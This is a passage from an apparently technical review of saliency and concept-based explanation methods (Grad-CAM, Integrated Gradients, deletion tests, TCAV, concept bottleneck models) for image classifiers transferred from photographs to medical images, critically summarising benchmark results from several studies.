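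On the medical images, Grad-CAM's PIC and AIC for ResNet-50 are 0.500 on all ten datasets, with almost no variation between images. The area under a straight line from 0 to 1 is exactly 0.5, so the curves may have had no usable points between the blurred image and the original. Without PIC and AIC, Grad-CAM's average rank is 6.25 on ImageNet and 7.67 on CT, so it still falls, but by 1.4 places instead of 3.6.

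Random Direction IG serves as a lower bound, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet it came last as expected, with an average rank of 10.33. On CT it averaged 6.50, ahead of both occlusion and Grad-CAM. Either random directions happen to work well on CT scans, or the measures are poor at separating bad methods from good ones there. The second explanation seems more likely, since the average ranks are also close together on CT, between 4.83 and 7.78.

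Ranks can hide this kind of failure because even a tiny difference in score places one method above another. For ViT-Base on a dataset of kidney cells, all 11 methods had deletion areas between 0.389 and 0.391. The order in which pixels were removed made almost no difference to the network's confidence, yet the methods were still ranked from best to worst.

### Faithful maps and stable maps

Kowsar and colleagues found that a more faithful explanation method isn't necessarily more stable. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SmoothGrad was the most faithful method, with the lowest infidelity (0.075), but also the least stable, with the highest sensitivity (0.773). Occlusion had the highest infidelity (0.090) and a sensitivity of zero. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM and noise-averaged Integrated Gradients tied with an average rank of 3.33, but Grad-CAM was less stable, with a sensitivity of 0.400 compared with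 0.152.

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually improves both properties, so this result is unexpected. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that the two improve together in adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are smoother, but not in ordinary ones. They could not confirm this because their benchmark includes no adversarially trained networks.

The evidence on faithfulness is weaker than the evidence on stability. On ResNet-50, infidelity differed by only 0.015 between the best and worst methods, while it varied by about 0.18 from image to image. Because infidelity hardly separates the methods, it could appear unrelated to stability even if real faithfulness were closely related to stability. The researchers also rescaled the maps, which makes their infidelity scores less reliable.

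Some of the stability scores are also odd. Kowsar and colleagues attribute occlusion's sensitivity score of zero to its lack of randomness. But plain gradients involve no randomness either, and they scored 0.477. Occlusion also scored 0.467 on ViT-Base.

Stability also varied greatly with the type of image. SmoothGrad's sensitivity on ViT-Base (lower is more stable) was 0.897 on ImageNet but no more than 0.041 on nine of the ten medical datasets. Someone who chose a method for its stability on photographs would have rejected SmoothGrad, although it was one of the most stable methods on the medical images.

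### What the benchmark leaves out

Because the benchmark scores only correct predictions, it can't show how explanations behave when a transferred network makes mistakes.

A network can also meet the study's minimum AUROC of 0.80 while putting nearly every image into a single class, because AUROC depends only on the order of the network's scores. According to the supplementary tables, ResNet-50 did this on two medical datasets, one of retinas and one of kidney cells. The researchers kept both datasets but warned that PIC and AIC fail on them. They excluded the two chest X-ray datasets in MedMNIST, one for severe class imbalance and the other for unstable results.

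MedMNIST's standard images are 28 × 28 pixels, the same size as Fashion-MNIST pictures, and the researchers enlarged small images to 224 × 224. Explanation maps may therefore behave differently on these scans than on full-resolution ones. Some of the test sets are also small, and all the ultrasound results come from a single dataset with 156 test images.

The benchmark's main limitation as a study of transfer is its choice of networks. Kowsar and colleagues used ordinary pretrained weights for ImageNet, but weights already trained or adapted for the medical datasets when testing on those images. Because the images and weights changed together, the benchmark can't separate the effect of the new domain from that of the new weights. It also doesn't test whether features learned from photographs make explanations worse, because it includes no matching medical networks trained without photographs.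 Kowsar and colleagues recommend checking any method on the actual network and images before relying on it, and their results support this.

### What to put in place of a deleted pixel

Deletion tests must replace the deleted pixels with other values, and the network's confidence may fall just because the altered image is unlike any it was trained on.

A suitable replacement value depends on what the brightness means in that kind of image:

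- In a chest X-ray, black means air, so a black patch over the lung could look like the pocket of air around a collapsed lung.
- On a microscope slide, empty glass is nearly white, so a white patch looks like a gap in the tissue. A dark patch could look like a cluster of cell nuclei.
- In a retinal photograph, a small dark patch could look like bleeding.
- In Fashion-MNIST, black is the background, so painting part of a sleeve black makes the sleeve shorter.

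Neither the benchmark nor the breast MRI study below compares replacement values across kinds of image, so neither measures how much such effects matter. The MRI study does show how much the choice of value can matter within one kind of image.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on a classifier that labels breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The dataset has 1,022 single-breast scans, including 116 for testing. A pretrained DINOv3 backbone computes features for each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines these features into one prediction.

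The researchers deleted patches in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded the network's confidence. They tried four kinds of deletion. Three replaced each deleted patch with a single value: −10 ("black"), 10 ("white"), or the lowest value in the scan. The scans were normalized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both −10 and 10 were outside the range of the test images. The fourth, attention masking, removes a patch from the transformer's attention calculations, so it needs no replacement value.

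The table gives the deletion area, where lower is better, for a random map and four of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Map | Black | Lowest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
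| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM looks slightly worse than a random map when the deletion test uses black patches, but clearly better with any other kind of deletion. A team that tested only with black patches might conclude that none of these methods works.

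The black scores are all close to one third, probably because the black patches disrupt the network so badly that it outputs the same three probabilities for every scan. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average confidence over the three classes would be one third whatever the map.

Poolpol and colleagues say that fixed replacement values in general make the methods look similar to random maps. Their results support this for black but not for white, where Grad-CAM beats the random map by 0.077. They also emphasize that the order of the best two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, depends on the replacement. But the two never differ by more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap widely, so the data don't clearly establish an order.

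Attention masking separates the real maps from the random one most clearly, and the researchers recommend it. The clear separation counts in its favor but doesn't prove that it ranks the real methods correctly. It also works only for transformers, so it can't be used on a ResNet-50, which has no attention calculation from which to remove a patch.

### Which class, and how much of the image?

Poolpol and colleagues then used attention masking to examine the choice of class. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, for example "malignant". Some transformer methods, such as plotting the attention weights in the last layer, produce the same map for every class. Comparing the two directly gives Grad-CAM an advantage, because it uses information about which class to explain.

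To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. Its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random map's 0.512. That was worse than the last-layer attention map's 0.407, so Grad-CAM beat attention only when it could explain a particular class.

The averaged version also used absolute values of the gradients, whereas the usual Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence, and this difference could explain some of the loss. The usual Grad-CAM is more relevant in practice, because a doctor who wants to know why the network answered "malignant" needs a map for that class.

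The conclusion also depended on how much of the scan the researchers deleted. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better). The early part of the curve matters more if people look only at the brightest spots on a map.

Poolpol and colleagues say that the size of the deleted regions and the choice to track the predicted or the true class can also affect the result. They didn't vary either, so they can't say how large those effects are. They also studied only one task and one network.

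Looking at the maps would not have shown which method scored best. In a scan with a malignant lesion, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, though their deletion scores differed considerably. In a scan without a lesion, the two best-scoring methods produced noticeably different maps.

### The gap between the trouser legs

The choice of blank value affects explanation methods as well as tests. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of exactly 0 to the black gap between the trouser legs in a Fashion-MNIST picture, however large the gradient is there.

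A picture with three pixels is enough to show the consequences. Let l and r be the brightness of the left and right legs and g the brightness of the gap, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Suppose a classifier calculates its trouser score as

z = l + r − 2g

Trousers are (1, 0, 1), in the order left leg, gap, right leg, and score 2. A long skirt differs only in the gap, which it fills, so it is (1, 1, 1) and scores 0.

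The gradient is 1 for each leg and −2 for the gap, and it is the same everywhere because the model is linear. Integrated Gradients therefore gives these attributions for the trousers:

| Baseline | Left leg | Gap | Right leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gray (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three baselines score 0, so each row correctly accounts for the same total of 2. The black baseline compares the trousers with an empty picture, where the legs make the difference, while the white baseline compares them with the skirt, where the gap does. Both maps are correct for their own comparison, but only the white-baseline map would help explain why the classifier didn't answer "skirt".

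A deletion test may not reveal the omission. The map from the black baseline ranks the legs first, and the map from the white baseline ranks the gap first. If the test paints pixels black, deleting the gap changes nothing because it is already black. The score goes 2, 1, 0, 0 for the first map and 2, 2, 1, 0 for the second, giving areas of 0.67 and 1.33. If the test paints pixels white, the score goes 2, 2, 2, 0 for the first map and 2, 0, 0, 0 for the second, giving areas of 1.67 and 0.33.

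On each test, the map whose baseline matches the test's replacement value does better. A team that used black for both would find that the explanation and the test agreed well, and would have no sign that the gap mattered. Trying at least two replacement values would reveal the problem. Blur IG also avoids it in this case, because blurring turns the gap gray, which differs from its original value.

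The same thing can happen in a medical image when the finding is dark, such as the pocket of air around a collapsed lung. With a black baseline, the darkest pixels in that pocket would get little or no credit even if the classifier depended on them.

### Earlier evaluations on chest X-rays

Comparing an explanation map with a region marked by doctors avoids the problem of replacement values, because nothing in the image has to be deleted. Two research groups made this comparison for chest X-rays at the start of the decade.

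Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained networks, Inception-V3 and DenseNet-121, on one dataset of collapsed lungs and another of pneumonia. To measure localization, they treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lies in the marked region, and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. The results are for Inception-V3.

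| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (noise-averaged Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked regions, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the marked regions | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which sums Integrated Gradients over whole regions of the image, was the only method significantly better than the fixed average, a map that ignores the patient. The others did no better or did worse. The low score for Integrated Gradients on collapsed lungs might be partly due to the finding and the baseline both being dark. That can't be the whole reason, because the noise-averaged version was also the worst method on pneumonia, which is bright.

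Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to outline the disease if the aim is to locate it. This is sensible, but unlike the classifiers, such a network learned from the doctors' marks, so its higher score doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. A classifier might rely on a chest drain that lies mostly outside the marked region, as the researchers acknowledge.

Their randomization test is better evidence about faithfulness. They randomized the weights layer by layer, and a method passed if its final map resembled the original less than two different patients' maps resembled each other. Five of the eight methods failed on collapsed lungs, and two failed on pneumonia. XRAI, which localized best, failed on both. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two passed on both. On pneumonia, the random network's SmoothGrad maps matched the marked regions better than the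 trained network's did.

Arun and colleagues also trained Inception-V3 twice and compared the maps from the two networks, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For collapsed lungs, XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176. Low similarity may be due to a fault in the method, to the two networks having learned different cues, or both.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) also compared attribution methods with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on CheXpert X-rays as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings for comparison. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best of the seven methods tested.

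In the July 2022 version, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the comparison radiologists'. When only the most important point had to fall inside the outline, Grad-CAM was 29.4% worse. Its overlap was 76.2% worse for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The gap was largest for small findings with complex shapes. An earlier abstract also named findings that appear in several places, but the journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), mentions only size and shape.

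The classifier was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the point Grad-CAM marked as most important was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The map may have been too coarse for a thin tube, or the network may have used something else in the picture. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the network or the explanation method caused the mismatch.

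These figures are probably better than an ordinary classifier would achieve. Each comes from 30 combined networks, and the best single network had lower overlap on all ten findings. The figures also include only X-rays on which the classifier had correctly detected the finding.

Later work supports the warning more than the rankings. Kowsar and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the network and the data, and that a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Poolpol and colleagues again found that a map can highlight the right place and still do poorly in a deletion test. Grad-CAM's ranking varies. Saporta and colleagues found it the best method, Arun and colleagues found it no better than a fixed average, and on CT scans it came either first or last depending on the network.

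## Do more accurate transferred models have better explanations?

A more accurate transferred model doesn't reliably have better explanations. In one study, ImageNet pretraining improved a network's attribution maps on photographs of pets, where its accuracy was already almost perfect. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, pretraining raised the network's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87, but its maps stayed close to chance.

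### Eleven networks on pets and X-rays

Cedro and Chlebus trained 11 networks on three datasets, each with two classes: 4,369 X-rays for COVID-19, 12,047 X-rays for collapsed lungs, and 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs. They shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels and converted all of them, including the pet photographs, to grayscale.

Four ResNets with 18 to 101 layers and three DenseNets with 121 to 201 layers started from random weights. Of the other four networks, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and a DenseNet-121 was pretrained on the chest X-rays in CheXpert. The researchers first trained a new classifier on each frozen pretrained backbone, then fine-tuned the whole network.

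They used five explanation methods: input gradients, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation. Feature permutation swaps each 16 × 16 patch with the same patch from other images and measures how much the network's performance changes. They trained every network with three random seeds and explained 200 test images per seed.

The table compares the ResNet-50 trained from random weights with the one pretrained on ImageNet. The map scores are Relevance Rank Accuracy (RRA), and the chance level is the average share of the image that the marked regions cover. Cedro and Chlebus report these shares but don't use them as a baseline for RRA.

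| Measure | Pets | COVID-19 | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, random start | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, ImageNet start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Chance level for the maps | 0.297 | 0.181 | 0.014 |
| Grad-CAM, random start | 0.373 | 0.229 | 0.017 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet start | 0.458 | 0.266 | 0.017 |
| Input gradient, random start | 0.331 | 0.288 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient, ImageNet start | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.019 |

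On the pets, pretraining raised Grad-CAM's score from about 1.3 to 1.5 times chance. The other four methods' scores also improved. On the collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM scored 1.2 times chance with or without pretraining.

The AUROC gain of 0.10 on collapsed lungs overstates the benefit of pretraining, because the ResNet-50 with random starting weights trained badly on this dataset. Its AUROC varied widely between seeds, and a ResNet-18 with random starting weights reached 0.86. Cedro and Chlebus advise caution in interpreting the maps from the weak ResNet-50, but these maps were no further from the marked regions than those of the much more accurate pretrained network.

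Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse for the small marked regions on the collapsed lungs, but that can't be the only problem, because the finer methods weren't much better. The networks may rely on cues outside the marked regions, as Cedro and Chlebus suggest. The gradient maps may also be too noisy to show the right cue.

On the COVID-19 X-rays, pretraining raised the explanation score for Grad-CAM but lowered it for the input gradient, although both methods were applied to the same two networks.

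### What the statistical tests show

Cedro and Chlebus ran 60 tests of whether pretraining changed the quality of the maps. After correction for the number of tests, 30 showed a significant difference. The pretrained network did better in 15 of these, and in the other 15 the network trained from scratch did better or the two tied.

This even split includes 14 results from the DenseNet-121 pretrained on CheXpert, which failed to converge on pets and COVID-19 with all three seeds. Without those results the split is still even, at 8 to 8, with one tie counted in favor of the networks trained from scratch.

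Half of the tests also used a second score that was almost constant for most methods. Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) is the average of two shares: the share of positive attribution inside the marked region and the share of negative attribution outside it. If the region covers a share s of the image, a random map with both signs scores

(s + (1 − s))/2 = 0.5

whatever the size of the region. The three gradient-based methods other than Grad-CAM scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network on every dataset. With 600 images per group, a rank test can find a significant difference within that range, but it would be too small to matter.

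Grad-CAM has no negative values, so the second share is zero and its DPP can't exceed 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus give its baseline as 0, but a random positive map would score s/2, or about 0.149 on the pets. Grad-CAM's DPP rises from 0.181 without pretraining to 0.225 with it, which relative to that level is the same modest improvement as RRA shows.

The effect of ImageNet pretraining is clearer in the RRA results alone. All three significant results on pets favored the pretrained ResNet-50, but only one of four on X-rays did. One of the other three X-ray results is ambiguous because the average scores and the effect size point in opposite directions. Photograph features may therefore improve maps of photographs more than maps of X-rays, but seven results from one architecture are weak evidence.

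Larger networks didn't consistently have better maps either. In 90 tests of network size, the largest network in a family scored highest in 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and there was no significant difference in the other 48. Most of the significant differences were small.

### Similar accuracy, different maps

Two of the DenseNet-121s allow a nearly fair comparison of maps at equal accuracy. One was pretrained on CheXpert and the other was trained from scratch. On collapsed lungs, both reached an AUROC of 0.86, and both converged on this task. The input-gradient maps of the network trained from scratch scored 0.033, while those of the pretrained network scored 0.014, which is the chance level. Pretraining on the same kind of image seems to have made the maps worse without changing accuracy.

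The pretrained network may have learned from CheXpert to use cues outside the marked region, such as chest drains, but nobody tested this. The comparison also has only three networks on each side.

The comparison between the ImageNet and CheXpert networks doesn't establish that pretraining on photographs gives better maps than pretraining on X-rays. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 and the CheXpert network was a DenseNet-121, so they differed in architecture as well as pretraining images. The two vision transformers were available only in pretrained versions, so they provide no evidence about the effect of pretraining. On pets, both transformers reached an AUROC of 1.00, the same as the pretrained ResNet-50, but their Grad-CAM maps scored only 0.313 and 0.315, barely above chance. These low scores may be partly or entirely due to the doubtful way Grad-CAM was applied to transformers.

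Pretraining seems to have made the maps depend more on what the network had learned, though that doesn't make them right. When Cedro and Chlebus replaced the weights in ten layers of the ResNet-50 with random ones, its Grad-CAM maps of pets changed by 0.593 without pretraining and 0.904 with it, on a scale where 1 means no remaining correlation.

### How the maps change during fine-tuning

A transferred network usually becomes more accurate when fine-tuning unfreezes the backbone. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, examined how this affects the explanation maps. They trained three ImageNet-pretrained networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19, first for ten passes through the training data with the backbone frozen, then for ten more with layers unfrozen. AUROC rose from about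 0.97 to more than 0.99.

The researchers compared maps from before and after unfreezing on 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes can't explain any change in the maps. They made the maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM (which weights each position separately) and Grad-CAM++. For each image, they measured how much the highlighted areas in the before and after maps overlapped (IoU) and how strongly the maps correlated.

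| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

Measured by overlap, Inception-V3 had the most stable maps under LayerCAM, but DenseNet-201 had the most stable maps under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability means little unless it names the explanation method, and they recommend testing at least two methods.

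Their results suggest that the choice of measure matters even more. Under both methods, ranking the three networks by correlation reverses their order by overlap, so ResNet50V2 looks the least stable by overlap and the most stable by correlation.

The size of the highlighted area could explain this. Elangovan and Ting counted a pixel as highlighted if its value was at least about a fifth of the way up the map's range, which can include much of the image. If two unrelated maps each cover 80% of an image, they are expected to share about 64% of it and together cover about 96%, which gives an overlap of about 0.67. If fine-tuning makes a map concentrate on the center of the area it highlighted before, the overlap falls even though the map still highlights the same place. ResNet50V2's Grad-CAM++ maps did become much more concentrated.

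The averages also give tuberculosis more than half of the weight, although it makes up only 4.2% of the test images. The study has no marks from radiologists, so it can't show whether the new maps were better or worse than the old ones.

Fine-tuning can broaden or narrow a network's attention, depending on the images. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how widely CLIP's transformers spread their attention before and after fine-tuning. In the later layers of the version with 32-pixel patches, attention broadened in 7 of 8 training setups on EuroSAT satellite images and in none of 8 on pets. The difference was smaller with 16-pixel patches, where attention broadened in 5 of 6 setups on EuroSAT and 3 of 6 on pets.

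The proposed reason is that land use is visible in texture across the whole satellite image, whereas a pet's breed is visible only in the animal. If that is right, a broader map is better for satellite images, and a general preference for compact maps would penalize it. However, attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a prediction depends on.

### Adapting to a new hospital

Test-time adaptation methods adjust a trained classifier to images from a new hospital without using labels. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods and a control with no adaptation, using five networks and two collections of tissue images, in 2,958 runs.

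The stability score averages six measures of similarity between the maps before and after adaptation, and a score of 1 means the maps did not change. The table shows six of the methods. Calibration error is the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so an increase is bad.

| Method | Change in AUROC | Change in calibration error | Stability, all networks | Stability, ResNet-50 | Stability, EfficientNet-B3 |
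|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | −0.134 | +0.199 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LAME | 0.000 | +0.027 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SICL | 0.000 | −0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BN-Adapt | −0.016 | +0.010 | 0.786 | 0.633 | 0.479 |
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.482 |
| CoTTA | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.776 |

T3A, LAME and SICL have perfect stability because they leave the backbone unchanged. T3A replaces the classifier's description of each class with one based on confidently classified test images. LAME adjusts the predictions so that images with similar features get similar labels, and SICL rescales the confidence. The other three methods in the table change the backbone. BN-Adapt replaces the stored statistics in the network's normalization layers, Tent also trains the scaling weights in those layers, and CoTTA keeps training the network on the incoming images.

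T3A's maps had a stability of 1.000 even though AUROC fell by 0.134. T3A replaces the classifier's weights, which should normally change the maps because a class score depends on those weights as well as on the features. The stability suggests that the maps still explained the original classifier. If so, a pathologist could be reassured by a familiar map that no longer explained the prediction.

The opposite happened with Tent. Its maps changed a lot on EfficientNet-B3, where stability was only 0.482, but its average AUROC across all networks hardly changed. A fall in accuracy and a large change in the maps can therefore each happen without the other.

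The benchmark can't show what happens to explanations when adaptation works, because none of the methods raised average AUROC by more than 0.001. It also doesn't measure whether the new maps were better. Bahumanya and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the maps may be appropriate when the new slides have a different stain.

The transformers' maps were almost perfectly stable, with average scores of at least 0.997. But the researchers had frozen most of each transformer, so adaptation could change little. The result therefore doesn't show that transformers are inherently more stable than convolutional networks.

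### Training with captions

If a network learns to describe the parts of a bird, it might later focus more on those parts when it identifies the species. Kibria and Lafond (2026) tested this in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* with two copies of an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer. They trained one copy to classify 200 kinds of bird and the other to help a language model write captions. They then used the same settings to train both copies to classify the birds. A second experiment used 37 breeds of cat and dog.

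These are the results for a method that combines attention weights with gradients. The two confidence rows give the area under the curve as the researchers masked the image in steps. The last row is the second area minus the first, which measures how well a map separates important from unimportant regions. Kibria and Lafond don't report this difference.

| Measure | Birds, labels first | Birds, captions first | Pets, labels first | Pets, captions first |
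|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 84.7% | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| Share of the map on the background (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.528 | 0.479 |
| Confidence, most important regions masked first (lower is better) | 0.176 | 0.133 | 0.375 | 0.312 |
| Confidence, least important regions masked first (higher is better) | 0.772 | 0.705 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| Difference between the two | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.445 |

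The networks trained with captions were slightly less accurate, but their maps put less weight on the background. On the bird images, the maps also matched marked parts such as beaks and wings more closely. These results held for both explanation methods in the study.

It's less clear that the maps became more faithful. Kibria and Lafond take the caption-trained network's faster loss of confidence under masking as evidence that they did. But that network also lost confidence faster when the regions rated unimportant were masked first, so it may just have been more sensitive to missing patches. The difference between the two areas favors the caption-trained network on the pets and the one trained on ordinary labels on the birds.

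The captions may also have taught the network where people expect it to look. The bird captions describe visible features such as a red crown and leave out the background. That can't be the full explanation, because the pet captions described the surroundings too and the maps still improved. Both datasets contain ordinary photographs, so the study doesn't show whether training on radiology reports would improve maps of X-rays.

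### Adding explanations to a finished model

The ability to explain predictions can also be trained separately and added to an existing classifier. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP models in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet twice, once just to classify images and once to also score each patch's contribution. They trained the second version with target scores for the patches, which can come from people or from an existing method such as SHAP.

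Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's gives what the researchers call an explainability vector. They add it to a CLIP model that someone has already fine-tuned to classify a different kind of image:

θ_new = θ_target + (θ_source with explanations − θ_source without explanations)

If a weight is 0.8 in the ImageNet model without explanations and 0.9 in the model with them, the method adds 0.1 to the same weight in the target model. The researchers also scale these differences before adding them. The new model produces its predictions and patch scores together and requires no explanation data from the target images.

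A single "explainability vector" learned from ImageNet improved explanations on ten other datasets and mostly preserved accuracy. The researchers compared it with random vectors of the same length and report that the effect was specific to the explainability vector. They could also partly predict from features of the models how well the vector would transfer to a new dataset, with correlations above 0.7 for several measures of explanation quality.

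This is the best evidence that explanation quality can improve without a gain in accuracy, because the researchers changed explanation quality deliberately. But the method changes the classifier's weights, so the patch scores explain the edited model and may not describe the original one. It also needs models that share a starting checkpoint and use CLIP's fixed text encodings as their classifier, so it wouldn't work between an ImageNet ResNet-50 and a network pretrained on X-rays.

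### When better features do bring better maps

It is reasonable to expect better features to produce better maps, because no map can explain a distinction that the backbone doesn't make, and better features can capture distinctions that worse ones miss. The pet results fit this expectation. Haynes and colleagues also found that backbones pretrained on grayscale photographs did slightly better on chest X-rays than one pretrained on color photographs, both at detecting nodules and at highlighting them.

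However, a network can become more accurate by using a shortcut. Suppose 95% of X-rays that show a disease have a text tag and 95% of healthy ones don't. A classifier that uses only the tag would be 95% accurate, while one that uses the lungs might be 85% accurate. Faithful maps of the more accurate classifier would highlight the tag and get a worse localization score.

Better features are most likely to improve localization when the useful evidence is inside the marked region and the region is large enough for the explanation method to resolve. The pet photographs meet both conditions fairly well. In the collapsed-lung X-rays, the marked region is too small for Grad-CAM to resolve, and some of the useful evidence may be outside it, since a model can identify a collapsed lung from the presence of a chest drain.

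There is even less reason to expect accuracy to make maps more faithful. For example, multiplying each input to a linear classifier by its weight shows exactly how much that input contributes to the score, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

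## Do concepts and prototypes keep their meaning in a new domain?

Concept and prototype explanations can lose their meaning in a new domain even when the features support accurate predictions. With features learned from photographs, a support vector machine told normal from abnormal endoscopy images with an AUROC of 0.99. A classifier that compared the same features with stored examples reached only 0.84. The features contained the information needed to tell the images apart, but two images could have similar features for reasons unrelated to disease.

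### A direction for each concept

TCAV, a method from 2018, tests whether a classifier is sensitive to a property that the user chooses, such as "striped". As Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) summarize it in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, the method examines the features at one depth of the network and uses directional derivatives. The steps are:

1. Collect some images that show stripes and some that don't, and compute their features.
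2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For an image of the class in question, calculate how fast the class score z rises as the features f move along v: S = (∂z/∂f)·v.
4. Report the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

For a linear probe with weights w, the gradient is w for every image. S is therefore always w·v, so the share in step 4 is either 0% or 100%.

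Step 2 can produce a direction even if the backbone doesn't encode the concept. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with only 100 example images a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups, even random ones. The direction is evidence that the backbone encodes the concept only if it also separates images that weren't used to fit the classifier.

A direction that passes this test on photographs may represent something different in images of tissue. For example, a backbone might have two features, one for parallel lines and one for contrast.

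| Images | Lines | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with stripes | 3 | 3 |
| Photographs without stripes | 1 | 1 |
| Fibrous tissue | 3 | 1 |
| Other tissue | 1 | 2 |

In the photographs, striped things such as zebras also have high contrast. The direction from "without stripes" to "with stripes" is (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. In the tissue, the fibers are faint, and the direction from "other" to "fibrous" is (2, −1), or (0.89, −0.45) when scaled the same way.

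A tissue classifier with weights (1, −2) gives fibrous tissue a score of 3 − 2 = 1 and other tissue 1 − 4 = −3, so it separates the two. The concept score is −0.71 with the photograph direction and +1.79 with the tissue direction. A pathologist relying on the negative score would conclude that stripes count against fibrous tissue, although the classifier uses lines as evidence for it.

The calculation is correct in both cases, but the direction built from photographs measures what happens when lines and contrast rise together, and in this tissue they don't. A researcher can detect this problem by rebuilding the direction from tissue images and comparing the two. Here their cosine similarity is only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same direction.

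### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts a score for each named concept from the image's features, then predicts the label from those scores alone.

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built such a model, KnoBo, for chest X-rays and skin lesions. A language model turns passages from medical textbooks or research articles into questions, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung). It then infers the answer for each image in a separate collection from the image's written report. One logistic regression per concept learns from these answers to predict the concept from the image's features. A final linear layer turns the concept probabilities into a diagnosis.

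The language model also decides in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis. During training, the penalty for a weight W is

|tanh(W) − s|, averaged over all weights

where s is +1 or −1. A weight of 0.55 has a tanh of 0.5, so it costs 0.5 if the expected sign is positive and 1.5 if it is negative. There is no option of 0, so the penalty pushes even an irrelevant concept in one direction. It also makes the weights resemble medical opinion, which is a reason not to treat the resemblance as evidence that the data support that opinion.

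Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten datasets with a built-in shortcut. In training, positive images came from one group and negative images from another, such as men and women or two hospitals. The test images reversed the pairing. Ordinary models lost more than 63% of their performance on average. On the reversed images, KnoBo outperformed fine-tuned vision transformers by 41.8% on X-rays and 22.9% on skin lesions, with little loss when the pairing stayed the same. Yang and colleagues note that another bottleneck model for X-rays became robust only with a severe loss of performance on familiar data.

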